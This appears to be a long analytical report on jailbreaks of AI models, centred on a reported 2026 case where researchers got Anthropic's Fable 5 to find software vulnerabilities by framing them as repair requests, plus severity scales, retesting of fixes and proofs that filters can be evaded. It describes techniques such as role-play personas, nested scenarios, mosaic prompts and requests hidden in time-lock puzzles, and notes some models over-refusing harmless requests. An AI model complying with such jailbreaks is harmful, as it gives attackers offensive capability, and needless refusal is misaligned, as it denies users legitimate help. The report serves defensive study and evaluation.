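Anthropic also ran the comparison itself and did not say how many attempts each model had or whether the prompts contained hints. Hints matter because confirming a flaw that somebody has pointed out is much easier than finding it in a large program. Still, anyone with the report could repeat the test, and both Amazon and the government had the report. Anthropic says it reviewed the evidence with them over the two weeks before the model's return.

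### What the UK institute had found

On 12 June Anthropic stated that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Two weeks later CNAS summarised the system card that Anthropic had published with the model. According to that summary, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours, then extended it within days to agentic work over several turns.

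Both statements can be true because Anthropic defined its terms narrowly. In the launch announcement, it said that outside red-team organisations had found no universal jailbreaks "on long-form agentic tasks so far", and that the UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak in a footnote as one that lets the user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. An attack that works on single questions and some longer exchanges could fall short of that definition if it fails on long tasks or has to be adapted for each new task. CNAS does not call the institute's jailbreak universal either.

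But Anthropic's statement of 12 June made a broader claim than its launch announcement. It did not limit the claim to long agentic tasks or mention the institute's progress, so anyone who read only that statement would have thought the safeguards had done better than they had. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) was more measured and called breaking the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

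If CNAS's summary is accurate, on launch day Anthropic disclosed an attack that was arguably more worrying than the one that led to the suspension. The institute had apparently developed a way past the safeguards and was extending it to longer tasks. Amazon's researchers had found that the model would do some security work if they described it as something else.

Other tests before launch could easily have missed what Amazon found. One of Anthropic's partners sent Fable 5 openly harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of them. Outside researchers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours looking for universal jailbreaks. Neither exercise was designed to check whether an innocent-looking repair request would reveal a vulnerability.

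### The new classifier

Anthropic's engineers travelled to Washington over the weekend after the order. The company then reviewed the report, trained a new classifier against the behaviour it described, and tested the classifier. On 26 June the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

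Anthropic said the new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It did not publish the number of attempts behind this figure, how much the prompts varied, or a success rate for related techniques. The figure therefore establishes a fix only for the technique in the report.

Even for that technique, a small failure rate can matter if an attacker can keep trying. If each independent attempt had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the rare answers that get through lack enough detail to help an attacker. Because it stores conversations, Anthropic should also be able to notice a hundred such attempts fairly easily.

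A user blocked from Fable 5 could still get a similar result from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, unless that model refused. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. This is tolerable if Anthropic is right that the outputs were harmless. In that case, the new classifier is useful mainly because it keeps Fable 5 from being used for harder versions of the task, which the 99% figure does not directly measure.

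The change caused more false positives for programmers, though Anthropic did not say how many more. This is unsurprising, because the technique relied on asking for a repair, which programmers do routinely. A classifier has to use other clues to distinguish the repair requests that are really security work, and it will sometimes get them wrong.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models, tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* states that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement does not claim this.

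CAISI's opinion is useful because CAISI did not build the safeguards, but the public has only Anthropic's account of it. The opinion also complicates the official case for the suspension. The Commerce Department imposed the controls because of a weakness in the original safeguards, and its own specialists at CAISI then judged those safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both positions can be true, since strong safeguards can still have a serious weakness. But it is hard to tell how much the government changed its mind because of the new classifier, and how much because of the evidence about weaker models or the promises Anthropic made at the same time.

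### A scale for severity

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe the severity of a jailbreak, so they could disagree about whether the finding was minor or an emergency. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version within days of Fable 5's return. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

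The level depends on four scores:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. A jailbreak gets the top score of 4 if it produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0.
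- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models a person needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, as does one so easy to find that it might as well be public.

Assessors add the four scores to get an initial level, but if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. They can raise the initial level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if several findings were more dangerous together.

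*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the CJS scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while an example of a common database attack copied from ordinary tutorials is rated CJS-0.

The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component used by a huge number of programs, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. A jailbreak that did so today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

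CNAS had proposed its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. CNAS intended them for government officials deciding how to respond, and did not turn them into a numerical score.

| What the assessor asks | Anthropic's scale | CNAS's axes |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks, from material that is already available to severe harms otherwise out of reach |
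| How many kinds of request does it work for? | Breadth, within cybersecurity | Universality, within one subject or across several |
| Does it keep working during a long task? | No separate score | Depth, from one exchange to long agentic work |
| How much work does an attack still take? | Ease of weaponisation | No separate axis |
| Who can get or reproduce it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

CNAS's depth axis is a useful addition for cybersecurity, where a serious attack may take many steps. It would show the UK institute's progress from single questions to agentic work, which Anthropic's scale would reflect only indirectly, through breadth or ease of weaponisation. Anthropic's scale better distinguishes a technique anyone can use from one that still requires hours of expert effort for each attack.

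### Scoring the Amazon finding

Anthropic says other models could do everything the jailbroken Fable 5 did. On that account, the capability gain is zero and the finding scores CJS-0, even though the technique was simple and worked on several flaws.

The administration never published a score. The scores below are only illustrative, based on Sacks's description and what Moussouris reported about the method.

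| Axis | On Anthropic's account | On the administration's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models gave the same results | At or near 4, because the user reaches Mythos's offensive abilities |
| Breadth | Not scored | High if the technique removes the guardrails generally, lower if it only reveals flaws in code |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | Fairly high, since the request was simple, though the researchers also did manual work |
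| Discoverability | Not scored | Uncertain on 12 June, high once the press had described the technique |
| Likely level | CJS-0 | High or critical |

The discoverability score is uncertain because two of Anthropic's rules conflict. One gives full marks to a technique that is easy to find, and the other gives zero to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Before 12 June, the Amazon technique seems to have been both easy to find and confidential. The first rule seems the better guide here, because confidentiality offers little protection if the next person to try can find the same technique in an afternoon.

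Under CNAS's axes, the two accounts lead to less sharply different results. If Anthropic's account is right, the technique unlocks little and works in only one subject, but it could spread easily. CNAS's assessment doesn't stop when the attacker gains nothing, so officials would still record the risk of spread. They would probably ask for a patch, the mildest model-level response CNAS lists. If the administration's account is right, the severe harms and easy spread could justify the strongest model-level response, cutting off public access.

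Either scale would have narrowed the argument on 12 June. The difference between CJS-0 and a high or critical rating comes mostly from one score, the capability gain, and officials could have told Anthropic exactly what evidence would change their minds. Neither scale would have ended the argument, though, because the two sides disagreed about the facts that go into the scores.

The rule about zero capability gain also gives whoever chooses the comparison a lot of influence over the rating. If the assessor gives the jailbreak even a small score for capability gain, the other three scores count too, and a simple, public technique could be rated well above CJS-0. The comparison also makes one developer's rating depend on other developers' safeguards. If a rival releases a capable model with weak protection, jailbreaks of everyone else's models get lower severity ratings, even though the world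 has become more dangerous. This is partly reasonable, because a criminal can use the rival's model instead, but it gives developers a reason to set the baseline high.

Resilient Cyber objects that a scale owned by the companies it assesses will lack credibility, and would like an independent standards body to take it over. It favours OWASP, a security non-profit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project. Resilient Cyber also argues that severity depends on where the model is used. A jailbroken customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken model that can alter a company's computers, even if the same technique was used on both.

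Governments could misuse a jailbreak score by treating it as an automatic trigger for withdrawal. Software security has already had a similar problem with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), on which Anthropic modelled its proposal. CVSS rates flaws from 0 to 10. For years US federal agencies used its scores to set repair deadlines, even though a high score does not show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected computer. Resilient Cyber notes that the US cybersecurity agency has now replaced those rules with a decision process that takes such circumstances into account.

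Anthropic has begun to describe jailbreaks by severity in its own reports. In September, it said in the system card for Fable 5.1 that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This is more informative than a claim about universal jailbreaks, as long as readers remember that it does not rule out high-severity ones.

### The promises to the government

When it announced Fable 5's return, Anthropic promised closer cooperation with the US government. It will give officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its technical staff working alongside the officials. The company will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response so that others can test them. It will also provide computing power and dedicated teams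 for joint research, and work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic said it would begin introducing preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one already causing devastating damage to a power grid, as soon as it confirmed their severity. It was also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It gave no deadlines for less serious cases.

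Early access is the least new of these promises. Anthropic had worked with US officials on testing before release for nearly two years, and says the government took part in red-teaming Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but this did not prevent the crisis in June. The promises to report jailbreaks and share the repairs address what went wrong more directly, because officials first heard of the Amazon finding from Amazon's chief executive, not from Anthropic.

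Anthropic made all the promises, and they do not oblige the government to show a developer its evidence, allow time for a repair or explain what would count as one. An administration official told Axios that any future model above the Mythos level of capability would have to go through the government before release, but this does not settle what happens if someone finds a jailbreak after release. On the day of the suspension, Anthropic had said that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

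CNAS proposed a procedure that could supply some of those facts. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on models from across the industry, and then choose a response based on its severity. If this procedure had been in place in June, the tests on other companies' models would have checked Anthropic's main claim, and the variants could have included the harder code that Amazon's researchers apparently did not try.

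## Whether fixes last

An old jailbreak can work again after a developer retrains its model, loosens a classifier or launches a successor, so an announced fix may not last. Checking whether a fix still works means retrying the jailbreak, and few people publish the results. Published retests suggest that developers block many reported prompts, though sometimes only after months, and that newer models resist most old ones. There is less evidence that fixes stop reworded versions, and testers still find new jailbreaks of the latest systems within hours.

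### The reported prompt

In 2023, some jailbreaks kept working for months after they were posted publicly. Shen and colleagues found five prompts that succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, tested one jailbreak on the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. The jailbreak, which had the most user votes on a jailbreak-sharing website, asks the chatbot to play an amoral character. They wrote 100 questions that a chatbot should not answer directly, put them to each version with and without the jailbreak, and labelled every answer by hand. The table gives the share of questions each version answered.

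| Model | Without the jailbreak, March | Without the jailbreak, June | With the jailbreak, March | With the jailbreak, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21% | 5% | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 8% | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4 improved a great deal but still answered nearly a third of the questions. GPT-3.5 hardly changed, and its four-point drop may be chance, since between 2.8% and 7.0% of its answers differed when Chen and colleagues ran the same version twice on an opinion survey. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the average success rate of 55 jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 also barely changed, from 69% in the March version to 67% in the June version.

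OpenAI may not have set out to fix this jailbreak in GPT-4. Over the same three months, the share of opinion survey questions that GPT-4 answered fell from 98% to 22%, and the model became much worse at following simple formatting instructions. A jailbreak is a set of instructions, so a model that refuses more often and follows instructions less closely will probably resist more jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably also added a stronger safety layer.

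GPT-3.5 changed much more in the version dated 6 November 2023. The average success rate of the 55 jailbreaks fell to 10%, and the highest rate fell from nearly 100% to 48%. Without a jailbreak, all three versions answered about 41% or 42% of the forbidden questions, so OpenAI had apparently targeted the jailbreaks and left ordinary refusals alone. The fix missed some less popular jailbreaks. Of the 129 that Shen and colleagues sampled from smaller groups, three still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

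A fix can also arrive within days. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024), a study of jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, tested Google's Gemini Pro through its programming interface on 14 February 2024. A week later, the public chatbot blocked some of the same cases, and the researchers concluded that Google's staff had noticed the problem. But the two tests used different products, and the chatbot may have been stricter all along. It also refused some requests that the researchers thought it should have answered, such as how to romanticise something.

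Other techniques have lasted much longer. Futurism reports that a team at Ben-Gurion University found that one still worked on many leading chatbots more than seven months after its discovery.

### A shared jailbreak and a disputed fix

A jailbreak that works on several companies' chatbots needs a separate fix from each company. The CERT Coordination Center's public note *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025, VU#667211) describes two jailbreaks that each worked on different companies' models with almost identical wording.

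One of the two techniques, which its finder named "Inception", places an imagined scenario inside another. It affected ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek, Google's Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. The other begins by asking the chatbot how it should not reply, and affected all of these except Meta AI. CERT/CC considered both techniques low in severity on their own, but thought a weakness shared by so many systems made an attack more likely.

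CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March, and X, which was responsible for Grok, on 8 April. Most of the companies had 50 days to respond before it published the note on 25 April, but X had only 17.

There is little public record of their response. According to the note's summary, "various affected vendors" had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. But the list of vendors below it contains only one statement, from DeepSeek, which called the report a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability, and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC recorded the status of the six other companies on the list as unknown and said it had received no statement from them. Microsoft is not on the list. The note is also inconsistent about DeepSeek, which the description names as affected by Inception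 but the list marks as "not affected".

Some companies may have replied privately or fixed the problem without replying. But the CERT Coordination Center note does not show which services changed, or whether anybody tried the jailbreaks again afterwards.

Inception came up again in late 2026 in iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report that relays a security researcher's claims from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. In July the researcher, working with people from the CERT division at Carnegie Mellon University, had described seven ways to jailbreak language models. The models' answers included dangerous information about incendiary weapons, illegal drugs and uranium enrichment. Two of the techniques worked on Claude. The researcher reported them to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved".

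The researcher tried Inception again a few days before Anthropic's stock market flotation (18 November, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, 2026). The same prompts reportedly worked on Claude again. The researcher also says Anthropic did not answer messages about it.

This is one person's claim, and Anthropic does not appear to have replied to it publicly. How serious it is depends on which Claude model the researcher used, how often the prompts worked and how detailed the answers were. If the claim is correct, Anthropic may have fixed the jailbreak in one model and let it return in another. The original fix may also have stopped most attempts but not all, or Anthropic may never have made a fix. Companies sometimes close a report because they consider the problem minor, and that may be all "resolved" meant here. A published retest from July would have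 ruled out some of these explanations.

### Reworded prompts

Shen and colleagues tested what OpenAI's November 2023 safeguard was detecting. They took jailbreaks that had stopped working and replaced the forbidden question with a harmless one, such as what 1 + 1 equals, and GPT-3.5 still refused. The safeguard had apparently learned to recognise the text of the jailbreaks, whatever the user was asking for.

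This safeguard is a reasonable emergency measure because most people who copy a jailbreak from a website will not rewrite it, but it does little against those who do. When the researchers adapted the blocked prompts to get past the safeguard, the average success rate rose from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method.

The people who shared DAN, the best-known early jailbreak, kept revising it. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) compares successive versions of the prompt and finds that the newest succeeded in all 200 attempts, while older ones succeeded less often. The researchers say the older versions failed because OpenAI had gradually noticed these patterns and begun to block them. That is probably part of the explanation, but people also revised DAN to make it work on more subjects, so the oldest versions may never have been as effective.

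Training classifiers on generated variants of a jailbreak should make a fix less dependent on exact wording, but developers rarely publish how well a given fix handles variants.

### Later models

The most striking evidence that resistance carries over to new models comes from 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for AI flaws and catalogues known jailbreaks. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports the results when 0DIN ran the whole catalogue against three successive Claude models.

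| Model | Change from the model before | Known jailbreaks still working |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | no earlier figure | 130 |
| Opus 4.8 | down 30% | 91 |
| Fable 5 (test cut short) | down 88% | 11 |

OpenAI's replay of its own old jailbreaks points the same way, since GPT-6 Astra refused far more of those requests than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after releasing it, which ended 0DIN's test early. Hall therefore calls 11 a minimum and expected the count to rise once the model returned. He does not give the size of the catalogue, the number of attempts per jailbreak or the standard for counting one as working. Fable 5 also passed some blocked requests to Opus 4.8, on which 91 of the jailbreaks worked. If 0DIN counted only answers that Fable 5 wrote itself, users might have got forbidden answers in more than 11 cases.

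0DIN also sells a jailbreak scanner, which Hall promotes while recommending systematic testing against known attacks. This commercial interest casts more doubt on the warning that the number of working jailbreaks will rise than on the fall, because a company that sells such a scanner has little reason to understate how many jailbreaks work.

Improvement from one model to the next can be uneven. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* tested the same prompts on GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4. In one category of forbidden request, the number of successful jailbreaks fell by 38%, from 1,432 to 882. In two others it did not change, with 1,950 successes on each model.

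Refusals can also weaken from one model to the next. OpenAI tests its models on difficult conversations drawn from real use, without the safeguards added to the finished product. The share of acceptable answers about violent wrongdoing was 97.5% for GPT-5.2, 94.0% for GPT-5.5 and 93.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On hate speech, the share rose from 92.7% for GPT-5.2 to 98.2% for Sol. These are not jailbreak tests, and some of the differences may be due to chance, but the results suggest that a developer cannot assume a new model has kept all of its predecessor's resistance.

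### New jailbreaks of the newest systems

In its broadest sense, "fixed" would mean that no technique can get the forbidden output. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two recent OpenAI models and broke the safeguards of both.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI testers developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed system prevented AISI from verifying how well the final version held up.

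In the last independent test published of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, the safeguards failed completely. The fix may have worked, but the only information about what happened after that test comes from OpenAI.

AISI broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing, and it expected to find more jailbreaks even after OpenAI had addressed the ones AISI reported. A developer can therefore fix every jailbreak a tester reports and still have a system that the same tester could soon break again.

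AISI had privileged access, so a criminal would probably need longer to find a jailbreak. Fast repairs should also shorten the time each jailbreak works, but they don't reduce the number still to be found.

### Why old prompts overstate robustness

Developers have often seen the old jailbreak prompts before a new model is tested on them, and may have trained the model on those prompts or built a classifier to catch them. A good result could therefore mean that the new model resists jailbreaks in general, or only that its developers had prepared for those prompts.

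Testing a new model on old jailbreaks can also make it look stronger than it is. A jailbreak usually gets into a collection because it worked on a model available at the time. Suppose attackers try 1,000 prompts on an old model and keep the 100 that work. They then run those 100 on a new model that is no stronger overall but has different weaknesses. Many will fail because they exploit the old model's weaknesses. Had the attackers tried all 1,000 on the new model, they might have found a different 100 that worked.

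This effect could account for part of the fall from 130 to 11 in 0DIN's results. People would have had time to fill the catalogue with jailbreaks that worked on the older Claude models, but almost nobody had yet had a chance to write one for Fable 5. Fable 5's new classifiers probably explain much of the fall too, but the replay cannot separate the two causes.

Collections also leave out the jailbreaks that attackers keep secret, which are the ones a developer is least likely to have trained against.

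Replaying old jailbreaks is still worth doing because it takes little effort and measures protection against people who copy prompts from the internet, who probably outnumber skilled attackers. If an old prompt works again, that is clear evidence of a regression, as the Inception claim would be if somebody confirmed it. Blocking old prompts is much weaker evidence that the system is safe.

### How to run a sound retest

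A good retest starts with the original prompt and then adds variants that the engineers did not use to build the fix. Someone else should write these, changing the wording, the language and the subject of the forbidden request. Holding back whole kinds of variation is better than picking examples at random from one large set, because random picks will closely resemble the training examples. For instance, if the fix was trained on English prompts about malware, the retest might include other languages and other kinds of cyberattack.

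The tester should also put harmless questions into the jailbreak, as Shen and colleagues did with arithmetic. If the system refuses those too, the fix probably depends on the jailbreak's wording, and an attacker may only need to reword the jailbreak. A separate set of ordinary requests would show whether the fix has made the product worse for everyone else.

Testers need to try each prompt many times, because the model chooses its words partly at random. If a jailbreak works with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can use this formula to find the highest success rate still plausible after n straight failures. The table uses the usual 95% confidence level.

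| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest plausible success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A jailbreak that works one time in seven can still be refused twenty times in a row. To claim that a prompt fails at least 99% of the time, a tester needs about 300 attempts with no successes, or more if any succeed. Repeated attempts at one prompt give almost no information about its variants, so a tester with limited time should spread the attempts over many variants.

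Test results also depend on the model's settings. Chen and colleagues turned the models' randomness down, which made their comparison between versions cleaner. A tester who wants to know what an attacker could get should use the settings that ordinary users have, or any they can choose that make jailbreaks more likely to work.

The retest also has to use the system that people can reach. OpenAI runs one of its main jailbreak evaluations on the model without the full set of production safeguards. This is a good way to check whether the model's own refusals have weakened, but it will overstate what an attacker can obtain from the finished product. A test with every safeguard on could understate it if some customers have a version without them. A company that sells a model through several services should therefore test each one and record the date and exact version. In the GPT-5.5 case, a problem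 with the deployed configuration left even a capable tester without an answer.

Retesting the old version at the same time helps. If the jailbreak no longer works there either, something in the test has changed, and the jailbreak's failure on the new version is weak evidence of a fix. The 2023 studies could make this comparison because OpenAI kept dated versions of its models available. The grading also has to stay the same. OpenAI warns against comparing its latest scores with those in earlier reports, because its policies, graders and test data change over time.

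Someone other than the developer should test whether a fix still works and be free to publish the result. The person who reported the jailbreak already has the prompts, but may be keen to show that the fix failed. A government institute or an outside laboratory has less of a stake in the result. It would need the original report, access to the finished system and permission to choose its own variants of the jailbreak. It would also need to repeat the test when new models are released, because a new model can undo an earlier fix.

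## Whether the whole class of jailbreaks can be closed

Engineers can sometimes eliminate a whole class of software flaws at once. For example, some programming languages check the length of every piece of text automatically, so an overlong name can't overwrite the memory next to it. There are reasons to doubt that anyone can do the same for jailbreaks. The boundary between allowed and forbidden requests is inexact, some harmful requests are identical to useful ones, and people may never run out of new techniques.

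### The inexact boundary

Developers train refusals and classifiers on a finite number of examples, so some harmful prompts will probably get past them. An attacker who searches long enough will then find one. CNAS concludes from similar reasoning that all models are vulnerable in principle, but adds that good defences can make attacks very difficult in practice.

However, an inexact boundary can make all its errors in one direction, by refusing harmless requests. A system that refuses everything has no jailbreaks, and a wide safety margin brings a real product closer to that, though it also blocks some harmless users. The argument therefore shows only that a useful system is likely to have gaps. Whether an attacker finds one depends on how many attempts the provider allows. Some researchers have tried to prove a stronger claim, that certain defences must fail however good the training data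 is.

### Behaviour that training makes rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied models whose training has made bad behaviour rare without removing it. They treat such a model as a mixture of two writers, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the model's probability distribution over sentences, P₋ is the badly behaved writer's distribution, and P₊ is the well-behaved writer's. The badly behaved writer's share, α, can be tiny but must be greater than zero.

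A language model tends to continue in the style of the text it has. If a prompt consists of sentences that the badly behaved writer would produce, each sentence makes that writer a more likely source of the text, and the model's behaviour shifts accordingly. Wolf and colleagues prove that there is always a prompt that brings out the bad behaviour, with a length in sentences of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

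Here β measures how much each sentence reveals about which writer produced it, and ε is how close the model must come to the badly behaved writer's average behaviour.

Because α appears inside a logarithm, making the behaviour much rarer only slightly lengthens the prompt needed to trigger it. Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments on Meta's Llama models that log 1/α is between 18 and 30, which puts the badly behaved writer's share between one in 66 million and one in 11 trillion. With their estimate of 5 to 20 for β, training that made the behaviour a thousand times rarer would add less than one and a half sentences to the prompt. In their experiments, about three sentences were enough to make one Llama chat model disagreeable, and adding an instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

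The proof assumes that the weights stay fixed during use, that the bad behaviour is still possible, and that the two writers produce text different enough to tell apart. These assumptions are plausible for many chatbots, although the two writers are a simplification. To run the test, the researchers had to imitate the badly behaved writer by fine-tuning a copy of the model, which someone attacking a closed model usually can't do.

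The theorem also covers only the model, and a provider has other defences. It can ban people who send jailbreaks, or screen prompts with a classifier, which may easily recognise a prompt full of text that a badly behaved writer would produce. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length might help, because corrupting a better-trained model takes a longer prompt. But a limit of a few sentences would stop people from asking about a contract or a page of code.

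### Answers that a filter cannot read

Checking the answer instead of the prompt also has limits. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a permitted way. A filter therefore can't always determine whether a program the model has written is malware. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory, but note that detecting malware is hard in practice too.

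The main proof concerns disguised answers. Suppose a filter permits some answers and forbids others based on their meaning. A forbidden answer is just as harmful after encryption if the user can decrypt it, and any permitted answer stands for a forbidden one in some code. A filter that has only the answer, and no information about which codes the user knows, must therefore permit everything or nothing.

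This proof assumes that the model can apply any code accurately, which models in 2023 often couldn't do without software tools. It also assumes that the filter checks only the answer. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't apply to a filter that also checks the request, and they didn't consider filters that check the model's internal activity. Anthropic's exchange classifier checks requests and answers together, and its probe checks internal activity.

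Reading the whole exchange doesn't help if every exchange is harmless on its own. Glukhov and colleagues describe a "mosaic prompt", in which a user asks for innocent components in separate conversations and then assembles them into something harmful. In the most extreme case, a system with only two permitted answers could leak a forbidden text one bit at a time. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 24,000 requests, so a provider that stores conversations would have plenty of time to notice. Smaller mosaics are harder to detect, but they are more useful to experts than to novices because the user has to know how the pieces fit together.

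Glukhov and colleagues think defences can still help. They recommend treating jailbreaks like the many other computer security problems that nobody can solve completely, and using access controls and user monitoring. They also say a provider could avoid the problem entirely by having the system accept and return only text from an approved list, but the chatbot would then be little more than "a large lookup table".

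### Filters weaker than the model

Providers usually make their classifiers much smaller than the model to save computing power. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that an attacker could exploit this difference if some common cryptographic assumptions hold.

Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but take a fixed amount of work to solve. In one such puzzle, the solver must compute r^(2^t) mod n, which means starting with a number r, squaring it t times in a row, and taking the remainder after dividing by n. The setter made n by multiplying two large prime numbers and can use them as a shortcut. Everyone else apparently has to do the squarings one after another, so more computers don't help.

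An attacker could encrypt a harmful request using the solution to a puzzle as the key, then hide the puzzle and the encrypted request in the arbitrary choices of wording in an innocent-looking prompt. A model that runs for long enough could recover the puzzle, solve it and follow the hidden request. A filter that runs for much less time than the model couldn't solve the puzzle, and without the solution it couldn't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

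Ball and colleagues prove that a model like this could exist, but not that existing chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude have the weakness. They had to construct a model that looks for hidden puzzles. They accept that its behaviour may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before. In 2016, for example, thieves stole more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain using a flaw that people had regarded as theoretical. This is a good reason not to trust small filters too much.

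Ball and colleagues also prove a result about output filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It applies only when harm is hard to recognise from the answer. Otherwise, they say, a filter would be trivial to build.

A provider has two ways around the proof about prompts. The proof covers only filters without access to the model's internals, so it doesn't rule out a probe like Anthropic's. The puzzle also only delays detection. A provider that stores conversations could re-examine suspicious ones later, using as much computing power as the model did, and ban the user, though the user would already have the answer by then.

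Each of these proofs rules out a guarantee for a particular kind of defence. They don't show how long an attacker would take to find a working prompt for a real system with several defences, or how often the provider would notice the search.

### One request with two purposes

Even a perfect filter would need someone to decide what it should block. Katie Moussouris, the security executive who read the Amazon researchers' paper on Fable 5, argues in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that some requests can't be divided into safe and dangerous ones. Defenders need a model to repair the flaws in a file, explain why each repair matters and write tests to confirm it works. An attacker can use the same output, because a repair shows where the flaw was and a test can show how to trigger it. She concludes that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because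 removing it would make the model worse at defence.

According to Fortune, Moussouris agreed that the technique was easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. She co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities. In a report in The Atlantic, quoted by Willison, she said that Anthropic was not paying her.

Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks the technique almost every time, which partly contradicts Moussouris. But the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, which fits her argument. In July, she published a follow-up titled "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

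Restricting access to verified users partly answers her argument. If two people send the same words, a provider that knows who they are can answer one and block the other. Anthropic does something like this with Mythos 5, which it gives only to selected partners. Moussouris doesn't seem to object to this, since she asked the government to restore the partners' access.

Verification works better when fewer honest people need to make the request. Few people have a legitimate reason to work with dangerous viruses, and most of them belong to an institution that can vouch for them. But nearly every programmer repairs code, including volunteers who maintain widely used software. If a provider reserved code repair for verified users, many of the people who fix security flaws would lose access to it.

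A provider could instead let everyone get help with ordinary repairs and verify only the people who want working exploits. Anthropic's published categories roughly follow this approach. Some requests are hard to classify. For example, a test for a security patch may amount to a simple exploit. Unverified users can also keep looking for wording that gets an exploit past the classifier, so verification makes blocking fairer but doesn't prevent jailbreaks.

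In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added controls on "intrusion software" so broad that they also covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Moussouris served on the US expert group that spent years renegotiating the rules and won exemptions for defensive work. Her point about overlap is strongest against rules like these, which restrict a capability for everyone.

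### Whether jailbreaks run out

If developers kept finding and blocking jailbreak techniques, there might eventually be few left to find. Security researchers have long disagreed about whether this happens with ordinary software flaws.

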